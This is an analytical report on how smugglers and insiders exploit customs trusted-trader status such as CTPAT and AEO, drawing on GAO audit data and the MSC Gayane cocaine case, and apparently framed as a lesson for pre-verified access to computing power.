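# How smugglers and insiders exploit trusted-trader and known-shipper status, and what this suggests for pre-verified access to computing power

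## What certified status gives a company, and how it can be abused

In a trusted-trader programme, a customs authority vets a company's security and in return inspects its cargo less or clears it faster. The United States has run one, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT, or C-TPAT in older sources), since November 2001. The European Union grants a comparable status called Authorised Economic Operator (AEO). Aviation security uses the related term "known shipper" for a sender whose legitimacy has been checked in advance so that its freight may travel on passenger aircraft.

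Certified status is the standing a company holds once a trusted-trader programme has accepted it. Honest traders want it because border delays cost money, while smugglers want it, or access to a company that has it, because officers are less likely to inspect the cargo. Sellers of large-scale computing, advanced chips and restricted AI services could offer a similar arrangement, vetting each customer once and then making fewer checks on each request. There is still little experience with pre-verified compute customers, but customs authorities have dealt with certified traders for almost 25 years.

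### Why authorities sort cargo by trust

Customs officers can open only a small share of the cargo that passes them. They can physically inspect between 2 and 10 per cent of the more than 90 million containers that European Union ports handle each year, according to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*, a summary of a report by the police agency Europol. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs CTPAT, told the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that it could not physically inspect every ocean container without disrupting commerce. Almost 7 million a year were then arriving at American seaports, according to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005).

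Opening a container is the most thorough check. More cheaply, officers can scan it, which means taking an X-ray or gamma-ray image of its contents, or screen it, which means assessing the shipment's data for signs of risk. U.S. federal law requires the authorities to screen every foreign container unloaded at an American seaport, and to scan or search any they have identified as high-risk before it leaves the port. The law also bars any container loaded on a ship abroad from entering the country unless imaging equipment has scanned it. The Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly postponed that wider requirement, so officers still rely largely on the risk assessment to decide which sea containers to scan.

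The share of commercial vehicles that CBP scanned at land crossings rose from 16 per cent in fiscal year 2020 to 27 per cent in fiscal year 2024, according to *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress. At the same hearing, the acting head of CBP's field operations said the agency scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025 (Sabatino, 2026, *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*). But somebody still has to look at each image, and officials at all four field offices that GAO consulted said they did not always have the staff to use the new machines fully. CBP did not expect to finish installing the planned machines until December 2029.

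As long as most vehicles pass without a scan, officers need a way to choose which ones to stop, and what they already know about the company behind the cargo is an easy basis for that choice. If CBP one day scans every truck, certified status will reduce checks less than it does now.

### How a company joins CTPAT

Almost 11,000 companies belonged to CTPAT in August 2025, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), and members accounted for over 51 per cent of American imports by value in fiscal year 2023. CBP had 157 staff for the programme, or about one for every 70 members. Importers were the largest group, at 30 per cent of members. The rest included trucking companies, airlines, shipping lines, customs brokers, port terminals, and manufacturers in Canada and Mexico. CBP vets companies rather than containers, and a single container may be handled by several members and several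 non-members on one journey.

Membership is voluntary. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, an applicant must show a history of moving international cargo, assess its supply chain against CBP's security criteria, and put the required measures in place. CBP then investigates the applicant's background and extensively reviews its documents, which it should complete within 90 days where practicable. In the programme's early years, CBP also checked importers against customs violation records and intelligence databases before giving them benefits. It held back about 20 per cent of applications at first because of shortcomings in their security profiles, but it told GAO that it would help companies fix poor profiles rather than reject them. This is a sensible way to improve honest firms' security, but it is less clear that it helps CBP identify dishonest ones.

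The minimum security criteria fall under twelve headings. Members must, for instance:

- screen their business partners by a written, risk-based process that includes checks for money laundering and terrorist funding;
- keep detailed procedures for issuing and controlling the high-security seals on containers;
- put barriers around yards and cargo buildings, and control who holds badges and access devices;
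- screen prospective employees and periodically check current ones;
- open an internal investigation as soon as they learn of a security-related incident.

Much of this is written procedure. A visiting specialist can confirm that the procedure exists and that staff appear to follow it, but not that a warehouse manager will refuse a bribe the following year.

### Tiers, risk scores and faster lanes

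CBP places members in three tiers. The table combines the statutory benefits with GAO's account of how CBP applies the tiers.

| Tier | What CBP has checked | What the member may receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certified | Documents and background | Conditional benefits, including a limited cut in risk scores |
| 2, validated | Security practices, which a specialist has visited and found to meet the minimum criteria | Lower risk scores, fewer examinations, and priority when an examination does take place |
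| 3, exceeding | Security practices, which CBP has found to go beyond the minimum | Further cuts in scores and examinations, and expedited release at every official threat level |

Benefits begin at certification, before validation. By law, CBP is to validate a new member within a year of certification "to the extent practicable", and again at least every four years. A company can therefore receive lighter scrutiny for a year, perhaps longer, before a CBP specialist visits it.

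The gap was once much wider. Until February 2004 CBP gave benefits as soon as it received an application, without reading the applicant's security profile. By November 2004 it had validated only about 10 per cent of its certified members. CBP and the company agreed beforehand which measures and sites the specialist would look at, so these validations were not independent audits. GAO recommended improvements to the validation process in 2008, and CBP had acted on them by the time GAO published *Supply Chain Security* (2017).

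The main benefit of certified status is a lower risk score, which generally makes an examination less likely. CBP runs the data on each arriving shipment through the Automated Targeting System, software that applies a set of rules to produce the score. Officers use the score to pick out shipments for closer inspection. How much a member's score is reduced depends on its tier.

For Tier 1, the law caps the reduction in a shipment's risk score at 20 per cent of the threshold above which it counts as high-risk. Certified status can therefore bring a shipment below the threshold only if its score would otherwise be less than 20 per cent above it. If the threshold were 100, for example, a shipment that would have scored 115 could fall to 95 and lose the high-risk label, while one that would have scored 130 could fall only to 110 and would keep it. Strong warning signs in the data can thus still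 outweigh Tier 1 status. At a seaport, officers must scan or search a high-risk container before it leaves. The provisions on Tiers 2 and 3 also allow lower scores but set no such cap.

No tier exempts a company from inspection. Officers may examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary, CBP has kept the option of random inspections, and other agencies select cargo by their own rules. The share of a certified company's shipments that officers still inspect is its residual inspection rate. A smuggler who uses that company's cargo is counting on a low rate.

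It is uncertain how much certification lowers the examination rate. In a 2014 guide to members' benefits, CBP claimed that entries from Tier 3 companies were 9 times less likely to undergo a security examination than those of non-members, and entries from Tier 2 companies about 3.5 times less likely. GAO then examined CBP's data for fiscal years 2011 to 2015 and found that members' shipments did not consistently have lower examination rates. This surprised CBP's staff, who looked further and concluded that the data or the formulas contained errors. Neither the published ratios nor GAO's contrary result is therefore a sound measure of what certified status is worth, even though CBP has since addressed GAO's recommendations on the matter.

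Other benefits save time more than they reduce scrutiny, though the two overlap:

- Free and Secure Trade (FAST) lanes are dedicated highway lanes at many crossings from Canada and Mexico, open to trucking companies that CBP has validated.
- The Advance Qualified Unlading Approval (AQUA) lane allows a qualifying shipping line to unload containers before CBP has cleared the vessel. The containers may come off the ship but may not leave CBP's control.
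- Some Tier 2 and Tier 3 importers may take most of a shipment home when CBP has selected only one of its containers for examination. The others must stay sealed and available until officers have finished. A non-member's containers would wait at the port.

CBP also relies on vetting done by foreign customs authorities. Under its 19 mutual recognition arrangements, which cover 45 countries, each authority can accept the other's validation findings. This spares companies a second round of visits, but it also means that weak vetting in one country can reduce inspection at another country's border.

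### The European and aviation counterparts

The Union Customs Code, the EU's basic customs law, provides for two forms of AEO status, and a company may hold both. One simplifies customs formalities, while the other covers security and safety and is closer to CTPAT. Applicants for either form need a clean customs and tax record, good control of their records and goods, and proof of solvency. Applicants for the security form must also meet security standards. In return, customs authorities carry out fewer physical and documentary checks on the company's goods and give it priority when they do select a consignment. National authorities examine applicants before granting the status, so AEO has no direct equivalent of CTPAT's conditional first tier.

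In the United States, airlines and freight forwarders may put cargo on a passenger aircraft only if it comes from a known shipper. This status once largely replaced inspection, but since August 2010 American law has required the screening of all cargo on passenger flights, including cargo from known shippers. European aviation rules give more weight to the sender. A "known consignor" secures its own freight at the point of origin, and an airline can load that freight without further screening if it has been protected throughout the chain of custody.

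### Four routes of abuse

All these schemes reduce checks on a company once it has been judged trustworthy. Smugglers can exploit that judgement in four main ways, which differ in who is dishonest and whether vetting could have caught the abuse. The examples are invented.

**A front company gains status itself.** A front company is set up or bought to look legitimate while serving a hidden purpose or owner. For example, traffickers might buy a small furniture importer that has traded uneventfully for ten years, and acquire its certified status with it. Vetting addresses this route most directly. Applicants must have a history of moving cargo, which hinders newly founded fronts, and CBP must suspend or expel a member that knowingly gives false information during validation. An old firm with a new hidden owner is harder to recognise because its past record is genuine.

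**An outsider borrows a genuine member's status.** Borrowed status means that someone else uses a real company's standing, identity or cargo, usually without that company's knowledge. For example, a gang might hide cocaine in a certified coffee importer's container, and the importer first learns of it from the police. CBP may have judged the importer correctly. The rules on seals, yards and business partners offer some protection, but cargo changes hands many times between factory and shop, and GAO regards every transfer as a potential breach.

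An **insider** is someone at a certified company who uses their job's access to cargo, systems or decisions to help smugglers. For example, a dispatcher at a certified trucking firm might tell a trafficker which trailer will cross the border on Thursday. The firm's owners may know nothing about it, and a background check covers only what the dispatcher did before the check.

**Smugglers corrupt an official inside the authority.** This insider works for the state rather than the company. A customs officer lets a truck through because a trafficker sent him its number plate that morning. CTPAT's criteria apply to companies, so they don't cover him. Officers have the discretion to stop a trusted company's truck on a hunch, and a corrupt officer can use that discretion to let the truck pass.

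One smuggling operation may combine several of these routes, but telling them apart still helps in choosing remedies. Stricter vetting of companies would help against front companies but do very little about corrupt officials.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Of the evidence on the four routes, programme records cover the most companies but often don't show who was at fault. Court cases and police studies describe particular schemes in detail, but only those that investigators uncovered. In a covert test, an official or researcher poses as a bad actor to see whether a control stops them. The number of attempts is therefore known, but the result applies only to the control and disguise tested. Formal models are used to calculate how smugglers and inspectors would respond to one another under stated assumptions, and their conclusions are only as reliable as the figures used.

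Except in deliberate tests, abuse is recorded only when someone discovers it. CTPAT staff identify most incidents involving members from CBP's seizure database, which officials told GAO contains only cases in which officers seized something. These seizures cannot be compared with a known total, because there are no comprehensive data on the quantity of foreign-produced drugs successfully smuggled into the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). Trusted-trader programmes make the problem worse because they are designed to reduce inspections of certified companies, so officers will find less contraband in those companies' cargo even if it contains as much as other cargo.

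## What programme records show about certified companies and contraband

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Pilot Program Act of 2023 required GAO to examine how often CTPAT members turn up in smuggling cases. GAO conducted the audit from October 2024 to January 2026 and covered fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It counted security incidents, which in CTPAT's records means entries of prohibited or harmful goods or people into the supply chain. A company can have an incident on its record without having done anything wrong, for instance because a stranger hid drugs in its container.

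Members of the programme were involved in about 2,200, or 1 per cent, of the roughly 215,000 incidents in the cargo supply chain over the five years. GAO traced these to 480 companies, about 4 per cent of the membership. Of the 480, 320 had a single incident and 160 had more than one. Just under half of the members' incidents involved drugs. Another 20 per cent fell into a mixed category that includes ammunition, weapons parts and unsafe consumer products, and 16 per cent involved intellectual property, such as counterfeit trademarks.

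The 1 per cent figure compares 2,200 with 215,000, but the two numbers come from different records, and CBP's staff did not count the same things in both. Members account for more than half of American imports by value, so a 1 per cent share of the incidents looks like an excellent record, and trade advisers have read it that way. Mondaq's *Keeping the Chain Secure*, a legal commentary, took the numbers to show that members are "generally doing a great job". The consultancy CT Strategies wrote that the figure reinforces the programme's aim of letting CBP class members as lower-risk.

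### Where the two numbers come from

The larger number comes from SEACATS, CBP's seizure database. The smaller one comes from an incident log, a spreadsheet that staff at CTPAT's headquarters update by hand. Each day they search the previous 24 hours of seizures, by mode of transport, for companies that belong to the programme, and enter what they find. They are instructed to make a separate entry for every member connected with an incident.

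GAO tested both sources for gaps and duplicates and considered them good enough for approximate totals. The audit did not cover the risk of fraud, which would include a front company lying to get into the programme, so it is little help in judging how often that happens.

### Comparing like with like

Express consignment companies, which run door-to-door courier services, account for 81 per cent of the 215,000 incidents. A packet of counterfeit watches sent by courier and a container holding a tonne of cocaine each count as one incident. The total therefore reflects courier traffic more than the containers, trucks and rail cars that CTPAT was mainly designed for.

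The members' 2,200 incidents equal roughly 5 per cent of the 41,000 or so that remain when express incidents are excluded. This figure is approximate because some of the members' incidents may also have involved express freight. It is better to compare one mode of transport at a time, so the table shows the log entries for member carriers alongside all incidents that CBP recorded for the same mode. The percentages are calculated from GAO's figures.

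| Mode | All incidents, 2020–2024 | Entries for member carriers, 2020–2024 | Ratio, 2020–2024 | Ratio, 2023 | Ratio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial air | 21,636 | 888 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Sea | 10,696 | 654 | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| Commercial truck | 4,475 | 306 | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Rail | 323 | 208 | 64% | 56% | 69% |

In every mode the ratio is well above 1 per cent, and for rail it is nearly two-thirds. These ratios are rough. CTPAT's staff also search systems other than the seizure database, so their log may include incidents without a seizure, such as people riding into the country on a freight train. The log can also contain several entries for one incident. In fiscal year 2020 it had 62 entries for member railways, but SEACATS had only 52 incidents on trains of any company, so the two sources do not match and the ratio is not a true share.

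The ratios also do not show that member carriers are worse than others, because they do not account for how much of each mode's traffic members carry. For member shipping lines, 6 per cent of the incidents would be a very good record if they carried 90 per cent of all sea containers, but a poor one if they carried 3 per cent. GAO gives the members' share of imports by value but not their share of sea, air, truck or rail traffic. The lack of these traffic shares also weakens the 1 per cent figure.

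### The jump in 2024

Logged incidents involving members, counted by type of contraband, rose from 245 in fiscal year 2023 to 1,043 in fiscal year 2024. CBP officials told GAO that around this time the programme began recording incidents involving fentanyl precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug, and seizures over small trademark violations.

The yearly figures fit this explanation. Intellectual property entries rose from none to 374, and entries in the mixed category rose from 16 to 371. These two categories account for nine-tenths of the increase. Drug entries fell from 200 to 99 over the same year. Nothing in these figures suggests that smugglers began using certified companies four times as much.

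The change in recording also weakens the 1 per cent figure. Counterfeit goods were the largest category, at 39 per cent of all incidents, but the members' log has only two intellectual property entries for the first four years. For most of the period, the total therefore included counterfeits, while the members' count left out nearly all of them. In 2024, when staff were recording counterfeits for members too, the members' entries came to 2.3 per cent of all incidents, or almost 9 per cent with express consignments excluded from the total. The ratio for sea carriers rose from 2 to 18 per cent that year.

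The finding that just under half of members' incidents concerned drugs needs the same care, because it averages two different periods. Drugs made up 81 per cent of the entries in the first four years and 9 per cent in 2024. For trafficking, the earlier years are probably the better guide to what CTPAT's staff found in members' cargo before they widened the log.

### Which members appear in the log

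The 4 per cent figure also hides large differences between kinds of company. It divides all the companies that had an incident at any time in five years by the membership on one date, August 2025. Some of the 480 may have left by then. With that caution, GAO's figures allow rough rates for several groups:

- Of about 3,300 importers, 49 had an incident, or between 1 and 2 per cent.
- Of about 2,000 foreign manufacturers, 22 did, or about 1 per cent.
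- Of about 2,000 trucking companies on the Canadian border, 71 did, or just under 4 per cent.
- Air and sea carriers together make up less than 1 per cent of members, which means fewer than 110 companies, and 65 of them had an incident.

More than half of the member airlines and shipping lines appear in the log at least once. The 31 airlines have 888 entries, an average of 29 each, and the 34 shipping lines average 19. The 58 trucking companies on the Mexican border have 66 entries, or little more than one each.

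This probably has a lot to do with how much cargo each kind of company handles. An airline or shipping line carries goods for many senders, any of whom may have packed something illegal. Customs brokers are the largest group among the 480, with 153 companies, and a broker may only submit the paperwork and payments for a shipment. A high count is therefore weak evidence against a carrier or broker, but it does show that certifying a carrier gives little assurance about what its customers have packed.

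None of GAO's breakdowns separates companies that smuggled from companies whose cargo someone else used for smuggling. CBP officials said staff may record every member connected with an incident before the programme has investigated which were at fault. For example, GAO found four entries with the same date, place, drug and quantity, each naming a different member.

### Errors in the log

Some faults in the log inflate the count. One seizure can appear as several incidents if it involves several violations or several members. Some records are identical except that one lists the company under "Security" and another under "Trade Compliance", and a member can hold both designations at once.

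The log also undercounts incidents because it contains only those that headquarters staff notice. When a field office discovers an incident or a member reports one, staff write a narrative report in a separate system, the CTPAT Portal, and the programme does not systematically collect or analyse those reports. The acting director told GAO that, to his knowledge, members do not often report incidents themselves. Other officials could not say how many incidents the field offices identify.

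The log also omits any description of the seized goods in 1,493 records, or 39 per cent of the data. Nine records for Newark specify the airport or the seaport, while another 323 leave this out, name the wrong state or misspell the place. An analyst would have had trouble telling from this log whether smugglers were exploiting certified companies at a particular port.

### What CBP did after an incident

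CBP's guidance requires a "post-incident analysis" whenever a member is involved in a security incident. Staff are supposed to establish how culpable each member was and decide whether to suspend it, remove it or take no action. In five years they carried out 35 such analyses for about 2,200 incidents, a rate of less than 2 per cent.

Officials called the written guidance outdated and said that staff first ask the company for more information, then carry out the full analysis only if the programme's leadership tells them to. Some of the incidents were no doubt minor, and fully investigating every small trademark violation would be a poor use of the programme's staff. But CBP would have used the analysis to decide who was at fault. Since staff skipped it in nearly every case, it is impossible to tell from the records how many of the 480 companies were dishonest, how many were careless and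 how many were victims.

CBP's enforcement data show that it suspended or removed 166 of the 480 companies, or 35 per cent, but GAO concluded that the data were not reliable enough for the analysis it had planned. Among the 166 records, GAO found 30 instances in which CBP appeared to have recorded the same suspension more than once, and officials confirmed one example as a duplicate. If each instance added one extra record, about 136 actions would remain, or 28 per cent of the 480. Ninety-nine of the records lacked at least one piece of information, and 59 did not give the type or place of the incident.

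Where the records gave a type and a place, most of the actions concerned drug smuggling and incidents at the southwest border. Yet the trucking companies that cross that border account for under 3 per cent of the log's entries. Perhaps CBP acts more readily against a trucking firm caught with drugs than against an airline with many smaller seizures. Field offices near the border may also know of incidents that never reached the headquarters log.

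#### The air carrier

GAO also drew a random sample of five members and read CBP's detailed records on them. In eight incidents, staff had noted that they would not investigate and had given no further explanation. One of the five was an air carrier whose history GAO set out in full:

| Period | Incidents | What CBP did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 1, a seizure of prescription medication | Decided against an analysis and left the carrier's status unchanged |
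| Until October 2023 | 37 more | Suspended the carrier in October 2023 |
| During the suspension | 3 | Reinstated the carrier in April 2024 |
| From reinstatement to the end of September 2024 | 76, one of them on the day of reinstatement | No further enforcement action on record |

The carrier had 38 incidents in about two years before CBP suspended it, then 76 in under six months after CBP reinstated it. The new recording rules may explain part of this increase, since entries for all member airlines rose from 99 to 428 between 2023 and 2024. The records also do not show that anyone at the airline helped a smuggler. An airline with a very large cargo business might have this many seizures while following every rule.

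Even on that charitable reading, CBP's handling is hard to follow. If 38 incidents justified a suspension, one would expect CBP to have recorded why twice as many did not. If they merely reflected the airline's size, it is unclear why CBP suspended it. GAO complained that without written criteria or recorded reasons, the programme's supervisors could not tell which was the case.

### CBP's explanation and its response

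CBP officials said they decide each case on its circumstances and try to help a company correct its security before punishing it. The law permits CBP to suspend or remove a member that does not meet the requirements but does not oblige it to. There is a reasonable argument for patience, because a company that expects to lose its benefits after any incident has a motive not to report the next one.

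The law requires the programme to plan its staffing each year around its expected workload, but CBP had not included the work of responding to incidents. Officials told GAO that this was partly because they do not expect members to be involved in incidents. That reasoning is harder to defend because, in effect, it treats vetting as a reason not to prepare for the cases that vetting misses.

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, and GAO had marked them all as implemented by May 2026. CBP now plans to check a random sample of incident records each quarter, including incidents that field offices identify and those that members report themselves. It has drawn up a table linking types of incident to enforcement actions, which staff consider alongside mitigating and aggravating factors. It has also written an annual work plan that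 sets aside resources for incidents.

GAO closed the recommendations based on documents and officials' statements, so it is too early to know how staff will apply the new procedures. The changes also came too late to improve the figures for 2020 to 2024. If CBP follows its plan, its next count will include reports that the old log left out, so the number of recorded incidents may rise even if smuggling does not.

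### Earlier American evidence

The suspicion that smugglers seek out certified companies long predates this audit. In late 2008, CBP officers at Nogales, Arizona, found nearly 3,000 pounds of marijuana in a truck whose driver was certified to use the FAST lanes, according to ASIS International's *Moving Cargo Securely* (2010). CBP later reported several other seizures linked to CTPAT members.

*Program to help truckers attracts drug smugglers* (Associated Press, 23 November 2009) gives the best-known numbers from this period. Mexican trucking companies were then 6 per cent of CTPAT's 9,500 members but accounted for half of its 71 security violations over the previous two years. That is about 35 violations among some 570 companies, or roughly 16 times as many per company as the other members had.

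During three weeks in the spring of 2009, officers found nearly 13 tons of marijuana in trucks enrolled in the programme. One driver from Tijuana had papers for a load of toilet paper, but a dog led officers to five tons of marijuana in a hidden compartment. Nine out of ten enrolled trucks were crossing without anyone looking at their cargo.

Associated Press quoted a former director of a homeland security centre at Texas A&M University as saying the system "just tells the bad guys who to target". CBP kept the list of members secret, but some companies advertised their membership to win customers, and smugglers could then bribe or threaten their drivers. A trade lawyer said a Mexican trucking company had wanted to join but then withdrew, and he suspected that drug gangs were pressuring member companies. In another version of the same report, Fox News' *Trucker Program Attracts Mexican Drug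 Smugglers*, a former Mexican customs official said that smugglers used to set up their own short-lived companies but had switched to using major trucking corporations.

These accounts make the targeting plausible, and CBP was worried enough that the programme's director sent members a security bulletin in July 2009. But the 6 per cent and the 71 violations do not establish that certified status attracted smugglers, because they compare Mexican carriers with other members. Showing that would require comparing certified Mexican carriers with uncertified ones on the same roads, and the report gave no figures for uncertified carriers. Mexican carriers worked on a major drug route whether or not they belonged to CTPAT. They were also supervised more closely than other members, with a full customs inspection of the company every year instead of every three years.

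No published series covers both periods with the same definition, so the newer data do not show that the problem has gone away. Trucking companies on the Mexican border accounted for 66 log entries in the five years to 2024, but only six in each of the last three years. The 71 cases of 2009 were violations, while the recent log includes any involvement and omits whatever the field offices found.

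GAO had asked for better measures long before. It recommended a strategic plan for CTPAT in 2003 and measures of the programme's results in 2005, in an audit whose subtitle described reduced scrutiny "with Limited Assurance of Improved Security". In 2008 it found that CBP's measures still could not show whether members' supply chains had become more secure. According to OODA Loop's summary of that audit, *Challenges Remain for CBP Cargo Security Program* (2008), specialists who recommended improvements to a company did not have to verify that the company had made them, and CBP may have reduced its scrutiny of some companies before those improvements were in place.

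In 2017 GAO reported errors in the figures on CTPAT members' benefits and technical faults in the programme's data system that were hampering validation visits. CBP acted on GAO's recommendations, but it had published no strategic plan for the programme since November 2004, and it gave GAO a new one only in February 2026. For more than twenty years, the programme gave companies lighter treatment without a measure that could show whether they deserved it. GAO pointed out that proper measures might show that members' involvement in incidents had not improved, in which case CBP should not be lowering their risk scores.

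### The European record

The EU's larger programme grew from 512 AEO authorisations in 2008 to 18,210 in 2022. Companies with the status took part in 74 per cent of EU imports and 83 per cent of exports in 2020. These figures come from the European Court of Auditors' *Operadores económicos autorizados* (2023), its first audit of the programme. The auditors visited customs authorities in Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, examined how they had granted and managed the status for a sample of companies, inspected some of those companies' import declarations, and surveyed AEO companies across the EU.

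They concluded that the programme helps legitimate trade and strengthens supply chain security, although its management needs improvement. In their introduction they also treated it as fact that AEO companies commit noticeably fewer infringements than others, but gave no figure there. American commentators drew the same inference from the 1 per cent figure. Testing either claim requires comparing the number of infringements with the companies' share of traffic and of inspections.

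The EU is badly placed to carry out that test. The European Court of Auditors found that it had no quantitative targets for the programme and no reliable common framework for measuring its performance. Some member states used voluntary indicators, which the auditors considered unreliable. EU law denies AEO status to a trader that has seriously or repeatedly broken customs or tax rules, and applies the same condition to the people who run the company and the employees in charge of its customs affairs. But all five countries the auditors visited interpreted "serious or repeated" differently in their national rules, so a company might lose its status in one country for infringements that would not disqualify it in another.

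## Court cases: crews, airline staff and customs officers who worked for smugglers

CBP's incident log rarely shows who was at fault when officers found contraband in a certified company's cargo. Criminal courts have to decide whether each defendant was at fault, and the evidence they hear often explains how a scheme worked. The most detailed court record involving a certified company concerns the MSC Gayane, a container ship on which eight crew members hid about 20 tons of cocaine in 2019.

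### The crew of the MSC Gayane

MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company, then the world's second-largest container line and now the largest, was a CTPAT member when the container ship MSC Gayane reached Philadelphia on 17 June 2019. Officers found 15,582 bricks of cocaine in seven containers, according to U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE, 2019). Prosecutors valued the drugs at over $1 billion and called it the largest cocaine seizure in CBP's history, according to FreightWaves' *20 tons of coke = 40+ years in prison*.

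Eight of the 22 crew pleaded guilty to conspiring to possess cocaine with intent to distribute it. The jobs in the table and Penda's prison sentence come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *MSC Gayane Crew Member Sentenced to 5+ Years for Conspiracy*. The other details come from FreightWaves' *Case closed*, which drew on an investigation report that the court had unsealed.

| Crew member | Post | Recruited | Prison sentence |
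|---|---|---|---|
| Bosko Markovic | Chief officer | Before boarding | 7 years |
| Ivan Durasevic | Second officer | Before boarding | 6 years 6 months |
| Nenad Ilic | Engineer cadet | Before boarding | 7 years |
| Aleksandar Kavaja | Electrician | Before boarding | 7 years 4 months |
| Vladimir Penda | Fourth engineer | On board | 5 years 10 months |
| Stefan Bojevic | Assistant reeferman (refrigerated containers) | On board | 5 years |
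| Fonofaavae Tiasaga | Able seaman | On board | 5 years |
| Laauli Pulu | Ordinary seaman | On board | 5 years |

The sentences total almost 49 years. Prosecutors said that at least eight crew members took part, and that they did not have enough evidence to charge the captain or anyone else on board.

The ship left Europe in late April 2019, passed through the Panama Canal and went down the Pacific coast of South America. On several nights, speedboats came alongside the moving ship. Crew members lifted the cocaine aboard with the ship's crane, put it in containers of legitimate goods such as wine and dried nuts, and closed the doors with counterfeit seals. Six boats came on the way south and eight on the way back, according to the first affidavit, as summarised in *MSC Gayane Cocaine Bust* (Schuler, 2019). That affidavit identifies Durasevic as the crane operator, but the later investigation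 report identifies Ilic. The early statements are therefore more reliable on how the loading worked than on who did what.

This insider scheme also used other companies' cargo. CTPAT's criteria rely on seals, screened employees and controlled access to keep strangers away from containers. The Gayane's crew was allowed near the containers and had replacement seals. Markovic managed the cargo plan and knew where each container would come off the ship, so the group could keep the cocaine out of containers that officers at the next port were likely to open. He also controlled the crew's schedule, so the conspirators could be on duty together.

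Markovic had worked for MSC since 2008 and risen to second in command, on a salary of $108,000. An employer vetting him in 2019 would have seen eleven years of service and promotion. Prosecutors said he expected to earn more than $1 million from the smuggling. Durasevic said the traffickers had offered him $200,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), and Kavaja was to receive $50,000, about a year's pay.

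Kavaja told the judge he had no real choice. He said a stranger approached him in Montenegro five days before he sailed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The final cargo ship crewman charged in a 20-ton Philly cocaine bust* (2021). The man knew where Kavaja's family lived, handed him a phone and told him he now worked for the smugglers. Nearly all the other crewmen who asked for mercy described similar threats. Prosecutors answered that Kavaja had gone into the operation "with his eyes wide open". They also rejected the claim that Durasevic, the ship's third-ranking officer, had been powerless to resist.

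Both sides may be partly right, since the traffickers offered money and made threats. If Kavaja's account is accurate, they turned him from an ordinary employee into a smuggler within a week. Even a perfect background check when MSC hired him could have missed this.

The scheme had probably succeeded at least once before. Prosecutors dated the first meetings with speedboats to early 2019, several months before the ship's last voyage reached the Pacific. Tiasaga told agents he had received about 50,000 euros for helping on the previous voyage, and they found a stack of 50-euro notes hidden in a cigarette carton in his cabin. Durasevic, Ilic and Pulu had also been aboard for at least part of that voyage. Kavaja's lawyer said many of the others had admitted to smuggling on earlier journeys, while this was his client's first.

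DEA's *Montenegrin National Charged with Maritime Narcotrafficking of Over 20 Tons of Cocaine* (2022) later announced charges in the same case against one of the organisers, former heavyweight boxer Goran Gogic. His trial in November 2025 collapsed before opening statements because someone had offered a juror $100,000 to find him not guilty. Gogic pleaded guilty on 18 November 2026, and prosecutors plan to ask for 23 years in prison at his sentencing in February, according to KSL's *Ex-heavyweight boxer Goran Gogic pleads guilty to drug charge*.

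Prosecutors said Goran Gogic's network operated from about 2018 to 2020 and relied on corrupt sailors, some of them under his control. They linked it to seizures in 2019 on the MSC ships Gayane, Carlotta and Desiree. These details come from MiddleEasy's *Former Heavyweight Goran Gogic Pleads Guilty In Maritime Cocaine Case* (2026), a summary of the prosecutors' announcement.

### How officers came to search the ship

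Officially, ICE says a boarding team "detected anomalies" while examining the seven containers. This explains how officers found the drugs but not why they were examining that ship so closely. The court files do not settle whether anyone had tipped them off, although FreightWaves thought a tip-off was almost certain, given the number of officers waiting at the terminal.

*How a cocaine-smuggling cartel infiltrated the world's biggest shipping company* (2022), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation republished by the Buenos Aires Times, covers a much longer history. The magazine's reporters interviewed more than 100 people, many of them anonymously, so some of the account is hard to check. It begins in 2010, when British police arrested men on a fishing boat. Prosecutors accused them of collecting bags of cocaine that the crew of another MSC ship had thrown into the English Channel. A court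 convicted the men the following year, but they still maintain their innocence.

Police forces in four countries then compared cases. They found that traffickers had used the ships of several large carriers, and MSC's name came up often. In reports in 2013 and 2015, Montenegro's police described MSC seafarers as part of the smuggling networks. Around 2016, Dutch, Belgian and British officers warned the company directly, according to Jan Janse, the police chief for the port of Rotterdam. MSC says it has no record of meeting them in Geneva that year. Janse believes the company responded by adding security measures and changing the agency that supplied its Balkan crews.

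American investigators joined in when European police told them that some ships carrying cocaine to Europe also stopped briefly at U.S. ports. From about 2017, agents of Homeland Security Investigations, part of ICE, boarded ships approaching Philadelphia. They mostly found no drugs, but the searches gave them a chance to speak to crew members alone and develop informants. By 2018 they had concluded that Balkan sailors were loading cocaine onto MSC ships at sea.

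Seizures in early 2019 supported this theory. In February, agents found 3,200 pounds of cocaine on the Carlotta at Newark, and temperature records from its refrigerated containers indicated someone had opened several of them during the voyage. In March, officers in Philadelphia seized more than half a ton from the Desiree. In April, authorities in Peru and Panama found drugs on the Carlotta again and on a fourth MSC ship, the Avni.

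By June the agents had a search team ready and were waiting for intelligence on which ship to search. Patrol boats and a helicopter met the Gayane in Delaware Bay on 16 June, and more than 100 agents were waiting when it docked early the next morning. They believed it carried cocaine but did not know where. Coast Guard officers found traces of the drug on Durasevic's hands and arms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). After agents found cocaine in two containers, CBP's port director ordered his staff to unload and inspect all of the roughly 4,000 containers on the ship, which took nearly a week.

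Routine checks might well have missed the cargo, which was bound for Europe. Ports there can check 2 to 10 per cent of containers. If officers had picked containers at random at those rates, they would have had a 13 to 52 per cent chance of opening at least one of the seven. The crew's access to cargo data probably made the real odds lower. The agents succeeded because they already suspected particular crews and ships and had been gathering evidence against them for about two years.

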